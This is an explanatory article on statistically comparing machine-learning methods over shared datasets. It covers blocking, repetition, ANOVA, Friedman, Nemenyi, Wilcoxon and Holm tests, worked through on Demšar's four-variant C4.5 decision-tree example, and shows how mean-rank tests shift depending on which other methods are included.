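# Comparing machine-learning methods on shared datasets: blocking, repetition and equal test conditions

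## How a blocked comparison works

A learning algorithm, or method, turns training data into a fixed model that can label or forecast new cases. Researchers compare methods by scoring their models on shared datasets, using examples kept out of training. The scores usually depend much more on the dataset than on the method, because some prediction problems are easy for every method and others are hard for all. The standard remedy is blocking, a technique from the statistics of designed experiments. Researchers compare methods only within a block, which is a group of measurements that share the same conditions. Here a block is usually the set of scores that all the methods get on one dataset.

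Suppose two methods, A and B, each run on three datasets and get the following percentages of test cases right.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95 | 80 | 60 | 78.3 |
| Method B | 93 | 77 | 58 | 76.0 |
| A minus B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |

A scores higher on every dataset, by 2 or 3 points. Whether so small a margin means anything depends on how one measures chance variation. A paired t-test divides the average of the differences in the bottom row, 2.33, by its standard error, the amount by which such an average would typically vary from one sample of datasets to another. The three differences are nearly equal, so the standard error is 0.33 and the ratio, t, is 7.0. Two equally good methods would produce a ratio at least that far from zero about one time in fifty. An unpaired t-test treats the table as two unrelated groups of three scores. Its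 standard error therefore reflects the 35-point drop from dataset 1 to dataset 3, and comes to 14.3. The ratio falls to 0.16, and equally good methods would produce one at least that far from zero nearly nine times in ten.

Incomplete tables are a bigger problem. If A's developers report only datasets 2 and 3, and B's developers only datasets 1 and 2, A averages 70 and B averages 85. B looks 15 points better while losing on all three datasets. Both averages are calculated correctly, but only B's includes the easy dataset and only A's includes the hard one. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) raises the same concern in a benchmark of survival analysis, the prediction of how long it takes until an event such as a death. Its analysis starts from the warning that simple aggregate rankings often mix up an algorithm's ability with the difficulty of the datasets it ran on.

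### From wheat plots to datasets

Blocking began as a way to deal with uneven soil in field trials. In 1919 the statistician R. A. Fisher joined Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural research institute in England, where plots that got identical treatment repeatedly gave different harvests. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation*, illustrated this with an acre of wheat that Mercer and Hall harvested there in 1910, in 500 small plots. They had picked the acre because it looked uniform, and they treated all of it alike. Even after very local fluctuations were smoothed out, the yield ranged from about 27 bushels an acre in the poor patches to about 37 in the good ones, a spread of some 30 per cent. Comparing one patch of such a field with another could not detect a fertiliser that raised yield by 5 per cent.

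Neighbouring plots of land resemble each other more than distant ones do. So Fisher divided the land into blocks of neighbouring plots, gave each treatment one plot in every block, and compared treatments only within blocks. He called this local control. A larger experiment needs more land, which is more varied, but the extra variation lies between blocks and does not affect comparisons within them. This was Fisher's answer to people who argued that enlarging an experiment must stop helping at some point. Likewise, adding a dataset that is far harder than the rest does not make a blocked comparison less precise, provided it is harder for all the methods alike.

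He also complained about experimenters who laid out their plots in blocks but calculated the error as though they had not, so their error estimate still included variation that the layout had removed from the comparison. The unpaired t-test on the table above is the same mistake.

Blocking goes with two other principles. One is replication, the use of several plots for each treatment, which shrinks the error and lets the experimenter estimate how large it is. In a note on *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher recalled that experimenters had somewhat confused these two aims. Other measures, such as careful weighing, also help to shrink error, but Fisher (1934) wrote in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics* that "replication is the sole source of the estimate of error". The point came from experience at Rothamsted, where the meadow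 experiment, Park Grass, dates from 1856 and had no replication. Webster and Lark (2018) describe this lack as an obstacle that Fisher soon met when he began to analyse the station's records.

The remaining principle is randomisation, which means that chance decides which treatment goes on which plot within each block. Without it, the differences that the experimenter uses to estimate the error may not resemble the errors that affect the result, and a systematic layout can make the estimate consistently too large or too small. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, points out that when Fisher set out these principles in 1926, he could not name a single experiment successfully designed and analysed in this way. Within a decade, many national agricultural research organisations were using his ideas.

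In machine learning, different algorithms can train on the same examples and be tested on the same cases. Every method can therefore run on every block, so there is no need to assign methods to blocks at random. Statisticians call this a repeated-measures design, and Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, counts it among the benefits of machine learning. It is a large advantage over farming, where two wheat varieties cannot grow on the same plot in the same season, and over drug trials in which a doctor can usefully give each patient only one of the two drugs.

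Chance enters through which datasets the researchers happen to use, how they split each dataset into training and test parts, and the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as a neural network's starting weights. The experimenter controls some of this, since a program run again with the same seed makes the same random choices. Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss contrast this control with field studies in agriculture, and say that the real difficulty of computer experiments is posing the right questions.

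In *Design and Analysis of Classifier Learning Experiments in Bioinformatics*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın recommend randomizing by splitting the data at random, replicating by running each algorithm many times, and blocking by giving all the algorithms the same splits. These steps are easy, but practice lags behind. Of more than 1,500 papers they surveyed in three bioinformatics journals, 21 per cent used any statistical test to compare methods.

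The word "replication" has different meanings in field experiments and machine learning. In Fisher's simplest layout, each block holds one plot per treatment, so replicating means adding blocks. The machine-learning equivalent is running the methods on more datasets. Running the same method again on the same dataset, with a new seed or split, is repetition. Adding datasets and repeating runs reduce different parts of the error, and the formulas below show by how much.

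### The additive model

The usual way to write a blocked comparison down is to split every score into four parts:

score = overall mean + method effect + dataset effect + error

The method effect is how far a method's average score is above or below the overall mean. The dataset effect is how much easier or harder a dataset is for all methods alike. The error is the variation that the other terms don't account for. Williams gives the same model under its textbook name, two-way analysis of variance, with losses in place of scores.

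Now subtract B's score from A's on the same dataset. The overall mean and the dataset effect appear in both scores and cancel:

A's score − B's score = (A's effect − B's effect) + (A's error − B's error)

This quantity is the paired difference. Its only noise is a difference between two errors. Independent errors do not cancel on subtraction; their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. If one error has variance σ²error, the paired difference has variance 2σ²error, and the average of the paired differences over N datasets has

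variance with blocks = 2σ²error / N

Without blocks, each method runs on N datasets of its own. Each score then carries a random dataset effect as well as an error, with total variance σ²dataset + σ²error. A method's average has that variance divided by N, the two averages are independent, and so the difference between them has

variance without blocks = 2(σ²dataset + σ²error) / N

Blocking therefore cuts the variance by a factor of 1 + σ²dataset/σ²error. In the example, the three paired differences have a variance of 0.33, and half of that, 0.17, estimates σ²error. The covariance of A's and B's scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together, estimates σ²dataset as 307.5, so the factor is about 1,850. Without blocking, a researcher would need about 5,500 datasets for each method to match the precision of three shared datasets. The example is deliberately extreme, but the formula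 is general, and blocking reduces the variance more when the datasets differ more in difficulty.

Error bars on each method's own score don't account for pairing. In the example, A averages 78.3 and B averages 76.0, each with a standard error of 10.1, so the bars overlap almost completely even though A wins all three comparisons. Williams notes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, mainly asks for error bars of this kind in its paper checklist.

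The subtraction removes only the effects that the two methods share. Suppose A's developers tried a hundred settings on each dataset and B's tried five. The benefit of the extra tuning is counted as part of A's method effect, and adding more datasets will not separate the two. The same is true if the methods used different data splits or scoring software. The people who run the experiment have to make the conditions equal, because the subtraction cannot correct for unequal ones afterwards.

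The model also assumes that a point is worth the same on every dataset, which is disputable. A's 2-point lead removes more than a quarter of B's mistakes on dataset 1, where the error rate falls from 7 to 5 per cent, but less than a twentieth on dataset 3, where it falls from 42 to 40. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that the paired t-test makes sense only if the differences are comparable across datasets. Demšar adds that the test is sensitive to outliers and, below about 30 datasets, needs normally distributed differences. Nobody can check for normality with so few datasets. İrsoy and colleagues go further and see no sense in averaging performance over different datasets. Tests that use only the ranks avoid much of the problem. Demšar recommends them after examining several tests in theory and in experiments, and illustrates the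 calculation with decision trees on 14 datasets. These tests keep the blocks, because they rank the methods separately on each dataset, but they discard the size of the gap.

### When the gap changes from dataset to dataset

In the example A's lead is 2, 3 and 2 points. Real comparisons are rarely so steady. One method may do well on small datasets and badly on large ones, or win by 6 points here and lose by 2 there. Such a change in the gap between two methods from one dataset to another is an interaction, and it needs a term of its own:

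score = overall mean + method effect + dataset effect + interaction + error

The interaction belongs to one particular pairing of method and dataset, so subtracting B's score from A's does not remove it. Nor does repetition. If each method runs n times on every dataset, averaging those runs divides the variance of the error by n, but the interaction is the same in all n runs and survives the averaging untouched. Only other datasets, with interactions of their own, can average it away. Taking the interactions as independent draws with variance σ²interaction, the average difference over N datasets has

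variance = 2σ²interaction / N + 2σ²error / (Nn)

Both terms in the formula are divided by N, but only one is divided by n. If both standard deviations are 2 points, the formula gives the standard errors below.

| Datasets | Runs per dataset | Runs per method in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.265 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.899 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.894 |
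| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.400 |

Running twenty datasets once each gives about the same standard error as running ten datasets a hundred times each, with a fiftieth of the computing. More repetition cannot make the ten datasets more precise than the twenty, because their standard error never falls below 0.894. For a fixed number of runs, the formula always gives the smallest standard error when the runs are spread over as many datasets as possible.

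Repetition is still useful. With a single run per dataset, each paired difference mixes interaction and error. The test across datasets is still sound, because the spread of the differences contains both, but nobody can tell whether A lost on dataset 7 because of the dataset or because of an unlucky seed. Two or more runs per dataset separate interaction from error. Repetition can also be more practical, since finding and cleaning a new dataset can take much more work than another run on an old one. However, the formula assumes independent runs, and repeated splits of one dataset share most of their training examples. This problem becomes serious once researchers vary every source of chance in a deep-learning comparison.

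Agricultural statisticians have criticised Fisher's emphasis on replication, randomisation and local control for focusing on the component of variation that matters least in practice, and Speed accepts this criticism as valid. The error within one trial is often far smaller than the variation between years and between places, and sizeable interactions between places and years are not uncommon. A variety that clearly performs best in one field in one summer may therefore not be the best one to plant. In machine learning, variation between seeds and splits corresponds to the error within a trial, and variation between datasets corresponds to the variation between places and years.

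*LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024), a paper on comparing algorithms that search for good settings automatically, gives some evidence on the relative sizes of the seed and benchmark effects. It found no algorithm for which the seed explained the variation in performance, but it did find differences between the algorithms on each of the seven benchmarks it lists. This doesn't prove that the seed has no effect, and neural networks trained from scratch can be more sensitive to it. Still, with results like these, running a hundred seeds would not be worth the compute.

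An interaction can also be the most useful result. The model in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* includes the number of observations and features in each dataset, the share of cases that ended before the event occurred, and interactions among its terms. If A's lead depends on dataset size, a reader with a small dataset wants to know that, and an average over all sizes doesn't show it.

### Three questions, and what is random in each

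How much of this variation belongs in the standard error depends on the question the researcher is asking. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) distinguishes nine such questions, which Williams condenses into three. Both classifications rely on the distinction between fixed and random factors. A factor is fixed when the experimenter cares about the particular values tested, as with methods A and B. It is random when the values tested are a sample from a larger set about which the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion.

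| Question | What is random | Block | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trained model is better on this task? | Test cases | One test case | Independent test cases |
| Which learning algorithm is better on this task? | Training data and seeds, and test cases if there are few | One training set | Independent training sets |
| Which learning algorithm is better across tasks? | Datasets, with splits and seeds inside each | One dataset | Datasets |

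Dietterich illustrates the trained-model question with a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells. Every customer gets the same trained model, so only its performance on new cells matters. Each test case is a block. A blurred cell is hard for both of the models being compared, so subtracting one model's score on that cell from the other's removes the shared difficulty.

The number of test examples can overstate the sample size. Williams compares four classifiers that judge, second by second, whether a given mouse is visible in a video of its cage. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip, and neighbouring seconds are nearly identical. Williams therefore averages within each combination and uses 176 as the sample size.

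In the paired comparison, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, clearly beat a support vector machine (t = 7.06). But the comparison scored probabilities, and support vector machines do not produce well-calibrated ones. When Williams put the outputs of all the classifiers through the same calibration step, none of the three comparisons with logistic regression was decisive. The original comparison was paired correctly, but the classifiers' outputs were not equally well calibrated.

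Dietterich illustrates the comparison of learning algorithms on one task with an e-mail program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. The company ships the algorithm and each user trains a different model with it, so the training data are random too. Adding or deleting a few training examples can change a decision tree considerably, and training a neural network on the same data from different starting weights can produce a different model.

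Ideally, each algorithm would train on many separate training sets, with each set serving as a block. Few people have that much data, so they reuse what they have, often by cross-validation. They cut the data into parts, train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Blocking can be used within a dataset as well as between datasets. *Blocked Cross-Validation* (2023) presents a method for choosing among settings that treats the data cuts and the algorithm's own randomness as random blocks and the settings as the fixed factor, so every setting is tested with the same cuts and the same random behaviour.

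For most papers that introduce a new learning algorithm, the question that matters is the remaining one, whether the algorithm works better across tasks. Dietterich called this "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". Suppose A leads by half a point on average in the earlier case of ten datasets with a hundred runs each. If those ten datasets are all that anyone cares about, they are a fixed factor. The interaction is then part of the answer, and the standard error includes only the run-to-run error, 0.089. A's lead is 5.6 standard errors, so it is beyond reasonable doubt. If the ten stand for datasets in general, the interaction counts as noise, and the same runs and scores give a standard error of 0.899. A's lead is then 0.56 standard errors, which is no evidence that A is better.

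The variance that matters in a blocked comparison comes from differences between datasets, so Demšar insists that the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of test examples or repeated runs. This sample size can be as low as five and is usually well below 30. Repeated runs make the score on each dataset more precise.

Williams describes a test in which a graph neural network and a large language model each had to pick, from two versions of a sentence that mixes languages, the one a speaker had really produced. The test had 7,920 sentence pairs but only 11 language pairs. The language model was more accurate on seven language pairs and the graph network on four, but the only clear practical difference was on Turkish and English, where the language model was better. Williams then fitted a model that treats the 11 language pairs as draws from a larger population and used it to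 predict the result on a new language pair. The probability that the two systems would be practically equal was 0.74, with 0.21 for a language-model win and 0.05 for a graph-network win.

Predicting results on a new dataset requires an assumption about where datasets come from. Several of the analyses above treat the dataset as a random factor, as does *Domain-Based Benchmark Experiments*, which analyses a collection of datasets jointly. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) explicitly states the assumption that each benchmark is drawn from a probability distribution, and that the selected benchmarks should be representative of the problems the algorithms will solve.

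In a field trial, the experimenter creates the randomness by drawing lots for the plots. People instead choose benchmark datasets because they are public, tidy, the right size and familiar from earlier papers. The formula for the standard error does not account for this selection. If every dataset in a collection is small and clean, the paired differences may agree closely and the standard error may be tiny, but the result still applies only to small, clean datasets.

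A researcher can at least name the population of datasets in advance. *Domain-Based Benchmark Experiments* uses two examples. The first is the UCI repository, a well-known public collection that suits someone developing a new algorithm for general use. The second is a set of related problems about grasshoppers, where the aim was to choose the best algorithm for the prediction component of a particular software system. The next dataset for that system will probably look much like the previous ones, so it is reasonable to treat the tested datasets as a random sample. It is much harder to say what population the datasets in a general-purpose collection are a sample of, and adding more datasets from the same source does not solve that problem.

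## Four decision trees on fourteen datasets

Demšar's example of a blocked comparison is small enough to work through in full. It compares four versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree sorts each case by a series of questions about its features until the case reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Two of the program's settings matter here. The first, m, is the smallest number of training examples that a leaf may contain, and the second, cf, is a confidence level that controls how many branches the program cuts back after growing the tree.

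Plain C4.5 keeps m at 0 and cf at 0.25 on every dataset. C4.5+m picks the best of nine values of m for each dataset, C4.5+cf picks the best of four values of cf, and C4.5+m+cf tries all 36 combinations. The three tuned versions choose by cross-validation within the training data, so the test cases don't affect the choice. The amount of tuning differs on purpose, because the comparison tests whether tuning helps.

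All four methods ran on the same 14 two-class datasets from the UCI repository. The score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the tree scores a randomly chosen case of the target class higher than a randomly chosen case of the other class. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Each score below is an average over five-fold cross-validation. The rows run from the easiest dataset to the hardest. The last column gives the four methods' ranks on that dataset, in the same order as their scores, with 1 for the best.

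| Dataset | Dataset average | C4.5 | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m | C4.5+m+cf | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Voting | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 4, 2, 1, 3 |
| Wine | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.978 | 0.970 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Primary tumor | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 4, 1, 2.5, 2.5 |
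| Iris | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 1, 4, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Ionosphere | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.898 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Lymphography | 0.839 | 0.775 | 0.866 | 0.838 | 0.875 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Adult (sample) | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.798 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Liver disorders | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.609 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Cmc | 0.650 | 0.628 | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.657 | 4, 3, 1, 2 |
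| Rheum | 0.642 | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.669 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 2.5, 4, 2.5, 1 |
| Breast cancer | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.569 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Mean | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.827 | 3.143, 2.893, 2.000, 1.964 |

### Splitting up the variation

The method averages run from 0.805 to 0.827, a range of 0.022. The dataset averages run from 0.587 for breast cancer to 1.000 for mushroom, a range of 0.413. Analysis of variance tests these differences using the additive model described above.

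The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared differences between each of the 56 scores and the overall mean, 0.815, which comes to 1.3405. The datasets' share is the same calculation on the 14 dataset averages, multiplied by four because each average represents four scores. The methods' share uses the four method averages, multiplied by 14. The residual is the variation left after subtracting both shares from the total. Because each cell has only one score, the residual contains both run-to-run error and the interaction between dataset and method.

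| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1.3230 | 98.70% | 13 | 0.10177 |
| Methods | 0.0045 | 0.33% | 3 | 0.00149 |
| Residual | 0.0130 | 0.97% | 39 | 0.00033 |
| Total | 1.3405 | 100% | 55 | |

The degrees of freedom are the number of values free to vary. The 14 dataset averages have 13, because their overall mean is fixed. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. The test statistic, F, is the methods' mean square divided by the residual mean square, here 4.45. Its p-value, the probability that equally good methods would give an F at least this large, is about 0.009. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the four methods are not all equally good.

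An analysis that ignored the blocks would add the variation between datasets to the residual, raising the error mean square 77-fold to 0.0257 and lowering F to 0.058. If the methods were equally good, F would be larger than this about 98 times in a hundred. To match the precision of the blocked comparison, each method would need about 1,077 datasets of its own, or some 4,300 in total instead of 14.

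A large F does not show which methods differ. Tukey's test, the usual next step, sets one threshold for the gap between any two averages, adjusted for the number of pairs. Here the threshold is about 0.0185, and only the gap between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf, 0.0223, exceeds it.

Demšar does not trust this approach because analysis of variance assumes normally distributed errors, which is a minor worry, and sphericity, which is a bigger one. Sphericity means that the gap between two methods has the same variance across datasets for every pair of methods. This does not seem to hold in this table, where the gap between C4.5+cf and plain C4.5 has about three times the variance of the gap between C4.5+m+cf and C4.5+m. A single error estimate is therefore too small for some pairs and too large for others, which affects the pairwise follow-up more than the overall test.

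### From scores to ranks

The Friedman test is the rank version of the same analysis. It replaces each score with its rank on that dataset, giving tied methods the average of the places they share, and then averages each method's ranks. If all the methods were equally good, each mean rank would be near 2.5. The mean ranks in the bottom row of the table run from 1.964 for C4.5+m+cf to 3.143 for plain C4.5.

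With k methods, N datasets and mean ranks R, the statistic is

χ² = 12N / (k(k+1)) × [sum of R² − k(k+1)²/4]

The squared mean ranks add up to 26.105, the second term in the bracket is 25, and the factor in front is 8.4, so the statistic is 9.28. Iman and Davenport showed that this statistic is too conservative and proposed a corrected version:

F = (N−1)χ² / (N(k−1) − χ²) = (13 × 9.28) / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69

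The threshold at the 5 per cent level, with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom, is 2.85. The rank test therefore also rejects the hypothesis that the methods are equally good, though by a smaller margin than the analysis of variance.

On the voting data, C4.5+cf and C4.5+m+cf both score 0.975, but their printed ranks are 2 and 3 instead of 2.5 each, perhaps because their unrounded scores differed. Treating them as tied raises the corrected F to 3.99, which changes none of the conclusions so far but affects one gap discussed below.

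In theory, ranking loses power when the assumptions of the analysis of variance hold. Milton Friedman compared the two methods on 56 problems in 1940 and found that they mostly agreed. Demšar reprints the result. In two cases only the analysis of variance found a significant difference, and in four only the rank test did.

### All pairs, or one control

The four methods form six pairs. If six independent tests each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. The same formula gives 66 per cent for the 21 paired t-tests on seven methods that Demšar gives as an example of questionable practice.

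The Nemenyi test keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent by requiring two mean ranks to differ by at least a critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k+1) / 6N)

The value of q depends on the number of methods and is 2.569 for four. The square root is 0.488, so the critical difference is 1.25. The best and worst mean ranks are only 1.179 apart, so the test finds no significant difference between any two methods, even though the Friedman test found that some methods differ. Demšar explains that the follow-up test has less power, and that the only valid conclusion in such a case is that some methods differ.

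At the looser 10 per cent level the critical difference is 1.12. Plain C4.5 is then significantly worse than C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf, while C4.5+cf is not significantly different from any of the others. The data are not sufficient to place C4.5+cf in either group, and it would be wrong to say that it belongs to both.

Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram to show such results. It places each method on a line at its mean rank, with the best on the right, and a thick bar joins methods whose mean ranks do not differ significantly. These diagrams are still in use. *DCFO* (2025), for example, uses one with the Nemenyi test to compare four ways of explaining why a case counts as an outlier. Because that paper uses 50 datasets, the critical difference is only 0.66.

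If the researcher had decided before running anything to ask only whether tuning improves on plain C4.5, plain C4.5 would be the control and there would be three comparisons instead of six. The researcher would divide each gap in mean rank by 0.488 to get z, then convert z to a p-value. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

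| Method compared with plain C4.5 | Gap in mean rank | z | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf | 1.179 | 2.416 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| C4.5+m | 1.143 | 2.342 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| C4.5+cf | 0.250 | 0.512 | 0.607 | 0.050 |

The first two pass, so tuning m helps, with or without cf. The experiment gives no evidence that tuning cf alone helps. The simpler Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the strictest threshold for every comparison, which gives a critical difference of 1.16. The difference for C4.5+m+cf exceeds this, and the difference for C4.5+m falls just short.

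The same 56 scores thus give either no significant differences or two, depending on the question. Either result is legitimate only if the researcher chose the question before seeing the scores. A researcher who ran the Nemenyi test, found nothing, noticed plain C4.5 at the bottom of the table and only then made it the control would be selecting the two widest of the six gaps because they were wide. Holm's procedure would still correct for only three comparisons, so the chance of a false alarm would exceed 5 per cent. Here plain C4.5 is the natural control, since the other three methods are modifications of it. Where no method is the obvious baseline, a reader cannot tell from the results when the control was chosen.

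### Testing a single pair

To compare two methods, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the sizes of the differences between the two methods, whereas the Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset. *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification* (2026) confuses the two tests, describing the Wilcoxon test as ranking every method on each dataset and averaging the ranks, which is the Friedman procedure.

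The differences between C4.5+m and plain C4.5 are ranked by size, ignoring sign. The two zeros, on lung cancer and mushroom, share ranks 1 and 2 and so get 1.5 each. Adult and iris, with differences of +0.005 and −0.005, get 3.5 each. The largest difference, 0.063 in favour of C4.5+m on lymphography, gets rank 14. Plain C4.5 wins only on breast cancer (rank 7) and iris (rank 3.5). Counting one of the two ties in its favour, its ranks add up to 12, and those of C4.5+m add up to 93. C4.5+m is significantly better at the 5 per cent level, which for 14 datasets requires the smaller sum to be 21 or less.

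The paired t-test agrees, with an average difference of 0.0155 and a t of 2.85 against a threshold of 2.16. But if C4.5+m had scored 0.975 on lymphography instead of 0.838, t would fall to 1.80 and the difference would no longer be significant, even though C4.5+m would have a better record. The extreme value would raise the estimated spread proportionally more than the average. The Wilcoxon result would not change, because lymphography already has the highest rank.

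Averaging also treats a one-point difference as equally important on every dataset, and an excellent result on one dataset can hide poor results on several others. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, points out that it makes no sense to average an error of $30,000 in predicting house prices with an error of 3.3 in predicting the quality of red wine. Demšar accepts averages when the datasets are closely related, such as records of one disease from different hospitals. The Wilcoxon test is a compromise because it assumes that a larger difference means more than a smaller one, without assuming how much more.

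If even that assumption is too strong, the sign test can be used, which only counts wins. C4.5+m wins on 10 datasets and is credited with one of the two ties, for a total of 11, the minimum needed for significance with 14 datasets. The sign test is usually much weaker than the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, as it was when Demšar drew 1,000 random samples of ten datasets from a collection of forty. In almost all of those comparisons, the Wilcoxon test gave lower p-values than the t-test. This suggests that the conditions that favour the t-test are often missing, but it does not prove that the Wilcoxon test was right more often, because nobody knows which methods truly differ across real datasets.

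### Mean ranks depend on the other methods in the table

The main objection to the rank procedure is that the gap between the mean ranks of two methods, A and B, depends on the other methods in the comparison. A's mean rank is 1 plus its average number of head-to-head defeats per dataset, with a tie counted as half a defeat. A defeat by a third method therefore raises A's mean rank as much as a defeat by B does.

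The gap in average rank between C4.5+m and C4.5+m+cf depends on which other methods are in the table, even though their own scores stay the same. C4.5+m+cf beats C4.5+m on six datasets, loses on five and ties on three. With only these two methods in the table, C4.5+m has one more loss, so the gap is 1/14, or 0.071. Adding plain C4.5 widens the gap to 0.107, because, counting a tie as half a loss, C4.5+m has 3 losses to it (two outright and two ties) and C4.5+m+cf has only 2.5. Adding C4.5+cf as well narrows the gap to 0.036, because C4.5+m has 3.5 losses to it and C4.5+m+cf has 4.5 by the printed ranks. If the voting scores count as a tie, the gap is 0.071 again.

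These gaps are all tiny, but the dependence can also change whether a difference is significant. Removing C4.5+cf from the table and recomputing the ranks reduces the gap between plain C4.5 and C4.5+m+cf from 1.179 to 0.964. But the Nemenyi critical difference for three methods is only 0.89, so the difference between the two, which was not significant with four methods in the table, becomes significant.

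Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found the same problem in a larger experiment, with seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They compared naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, with hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate version. When the other two methods in the table were a decision tree and a classifier called AODE, z for the difference between the two Bayes classifiers was 3.06, above the significance threshold of 2.64. When a second, closely related decision tree replaced AODE, z was 2.46 and the difference was not significant. Of the ten ways to add two of the remaining classifiers to the pair, seven gave a significant difference. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the pair whatever else is in the table.

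The error can go in either direction. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that researchers often submit a new method together with weaker variants of it. Suppose the new method and an old rival each win on 10 of 20 datasets, and three variants of the new method always rank just behind it. The new method is second where the rival wins, but the rival is fifth where the new method wins, because the variants also beat it there. The mean ranks are 1.5 for the new method and 3.0 for the rival. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.36 for five methods, so the new method counts as significantly better even though the two won equally often.

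In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, adding other methods made a real difference harder to detect. B was truly better than A, and on 20 datasets the sign test detected this 94 per cent of the time. When three much stronger methods were added to the comparison, the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6 per cent of the time. The stronger methods rank above both A and B on every dataset, so they don't change the difference in rank between A and B, but comparing more methods raises the difference in mean rank that every pair needs for significance.

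If one method finishes one place ahead of another on every dataset, their mean ranks differ by exactly 1. With four methods and 14 datasets the critical difference is 1.25, so the Nemenyi test cannot separate the two, even though 14 wins out of 14 gives a p-value of about 0.0001 on the sign test. It would take 22 datasets to bring the critical difference down to 1. Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker (2025) ran into this limit in *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*. In their simulations with five methods and 20 test cases, the Nemenyi test never gave every method a separate rank, however far apart they set the methods.

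### A better test, and what it leaves unsolved

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing every pair with the Wilcoxon test or the sign test, with a correction such as Holm's for the number of pairs. Foucart and colleagues found this more powerful than the Nemenyi test, with false alarms at or below about 5 per cent. The Wilcoxon test assumes that differences are symmetric, which was true in their simulations but may not be true of real data. Foucart and colleagues also use the test results to give each method a range of plausible ranks. The best rank is 1 plus the number of methods that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse.

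Many critical difference diagrams now use this procedure. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025), for example, places methods by mean rank but draws the bars from pairwise Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. The uncorrected p-value for each pair no longer depends on the other methods, but the mean ranks and the correction still do.

In Demšar's table, whether plain C4.5 and C4.5+m differ significantly depends on whether C4.5+cf is included. The exact p-value of their Wilcoxon comparison, counting ties as before, is 0.0085. This is the smallest of the six p-values in the four-method table, so Holm's procedure compares it with 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The p-value is slightly larger, so the procedure stops without declaring any pair different. Without C4.5+cf there are only three pairs, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0167, and the difference is significant. Discarding the tied datasets,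 as some software does, would make the difference significant even with all four methods.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, show the same effect on classifiers for time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. In one comparison, based on published accuracies on 108 datasets, DrCIF had a worse mean rank than InceptionTime, but the difference was not significant. They then replaced ResNet, a weaker relative of InceptionTime, with STSF, a weaker relative of DrCIF. DrCIF now had the better mean rank and the difference was significant, although neither classifier's accuracy had changed on any dataset.

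They also fixed a core of four classifiers and combined it with every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. One such core produced four different patterns of significant differences, which came from 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 sets of companions. A researcher could therefore get a preferred pattern by choosing the companions, or influence the pattern without meaning to.

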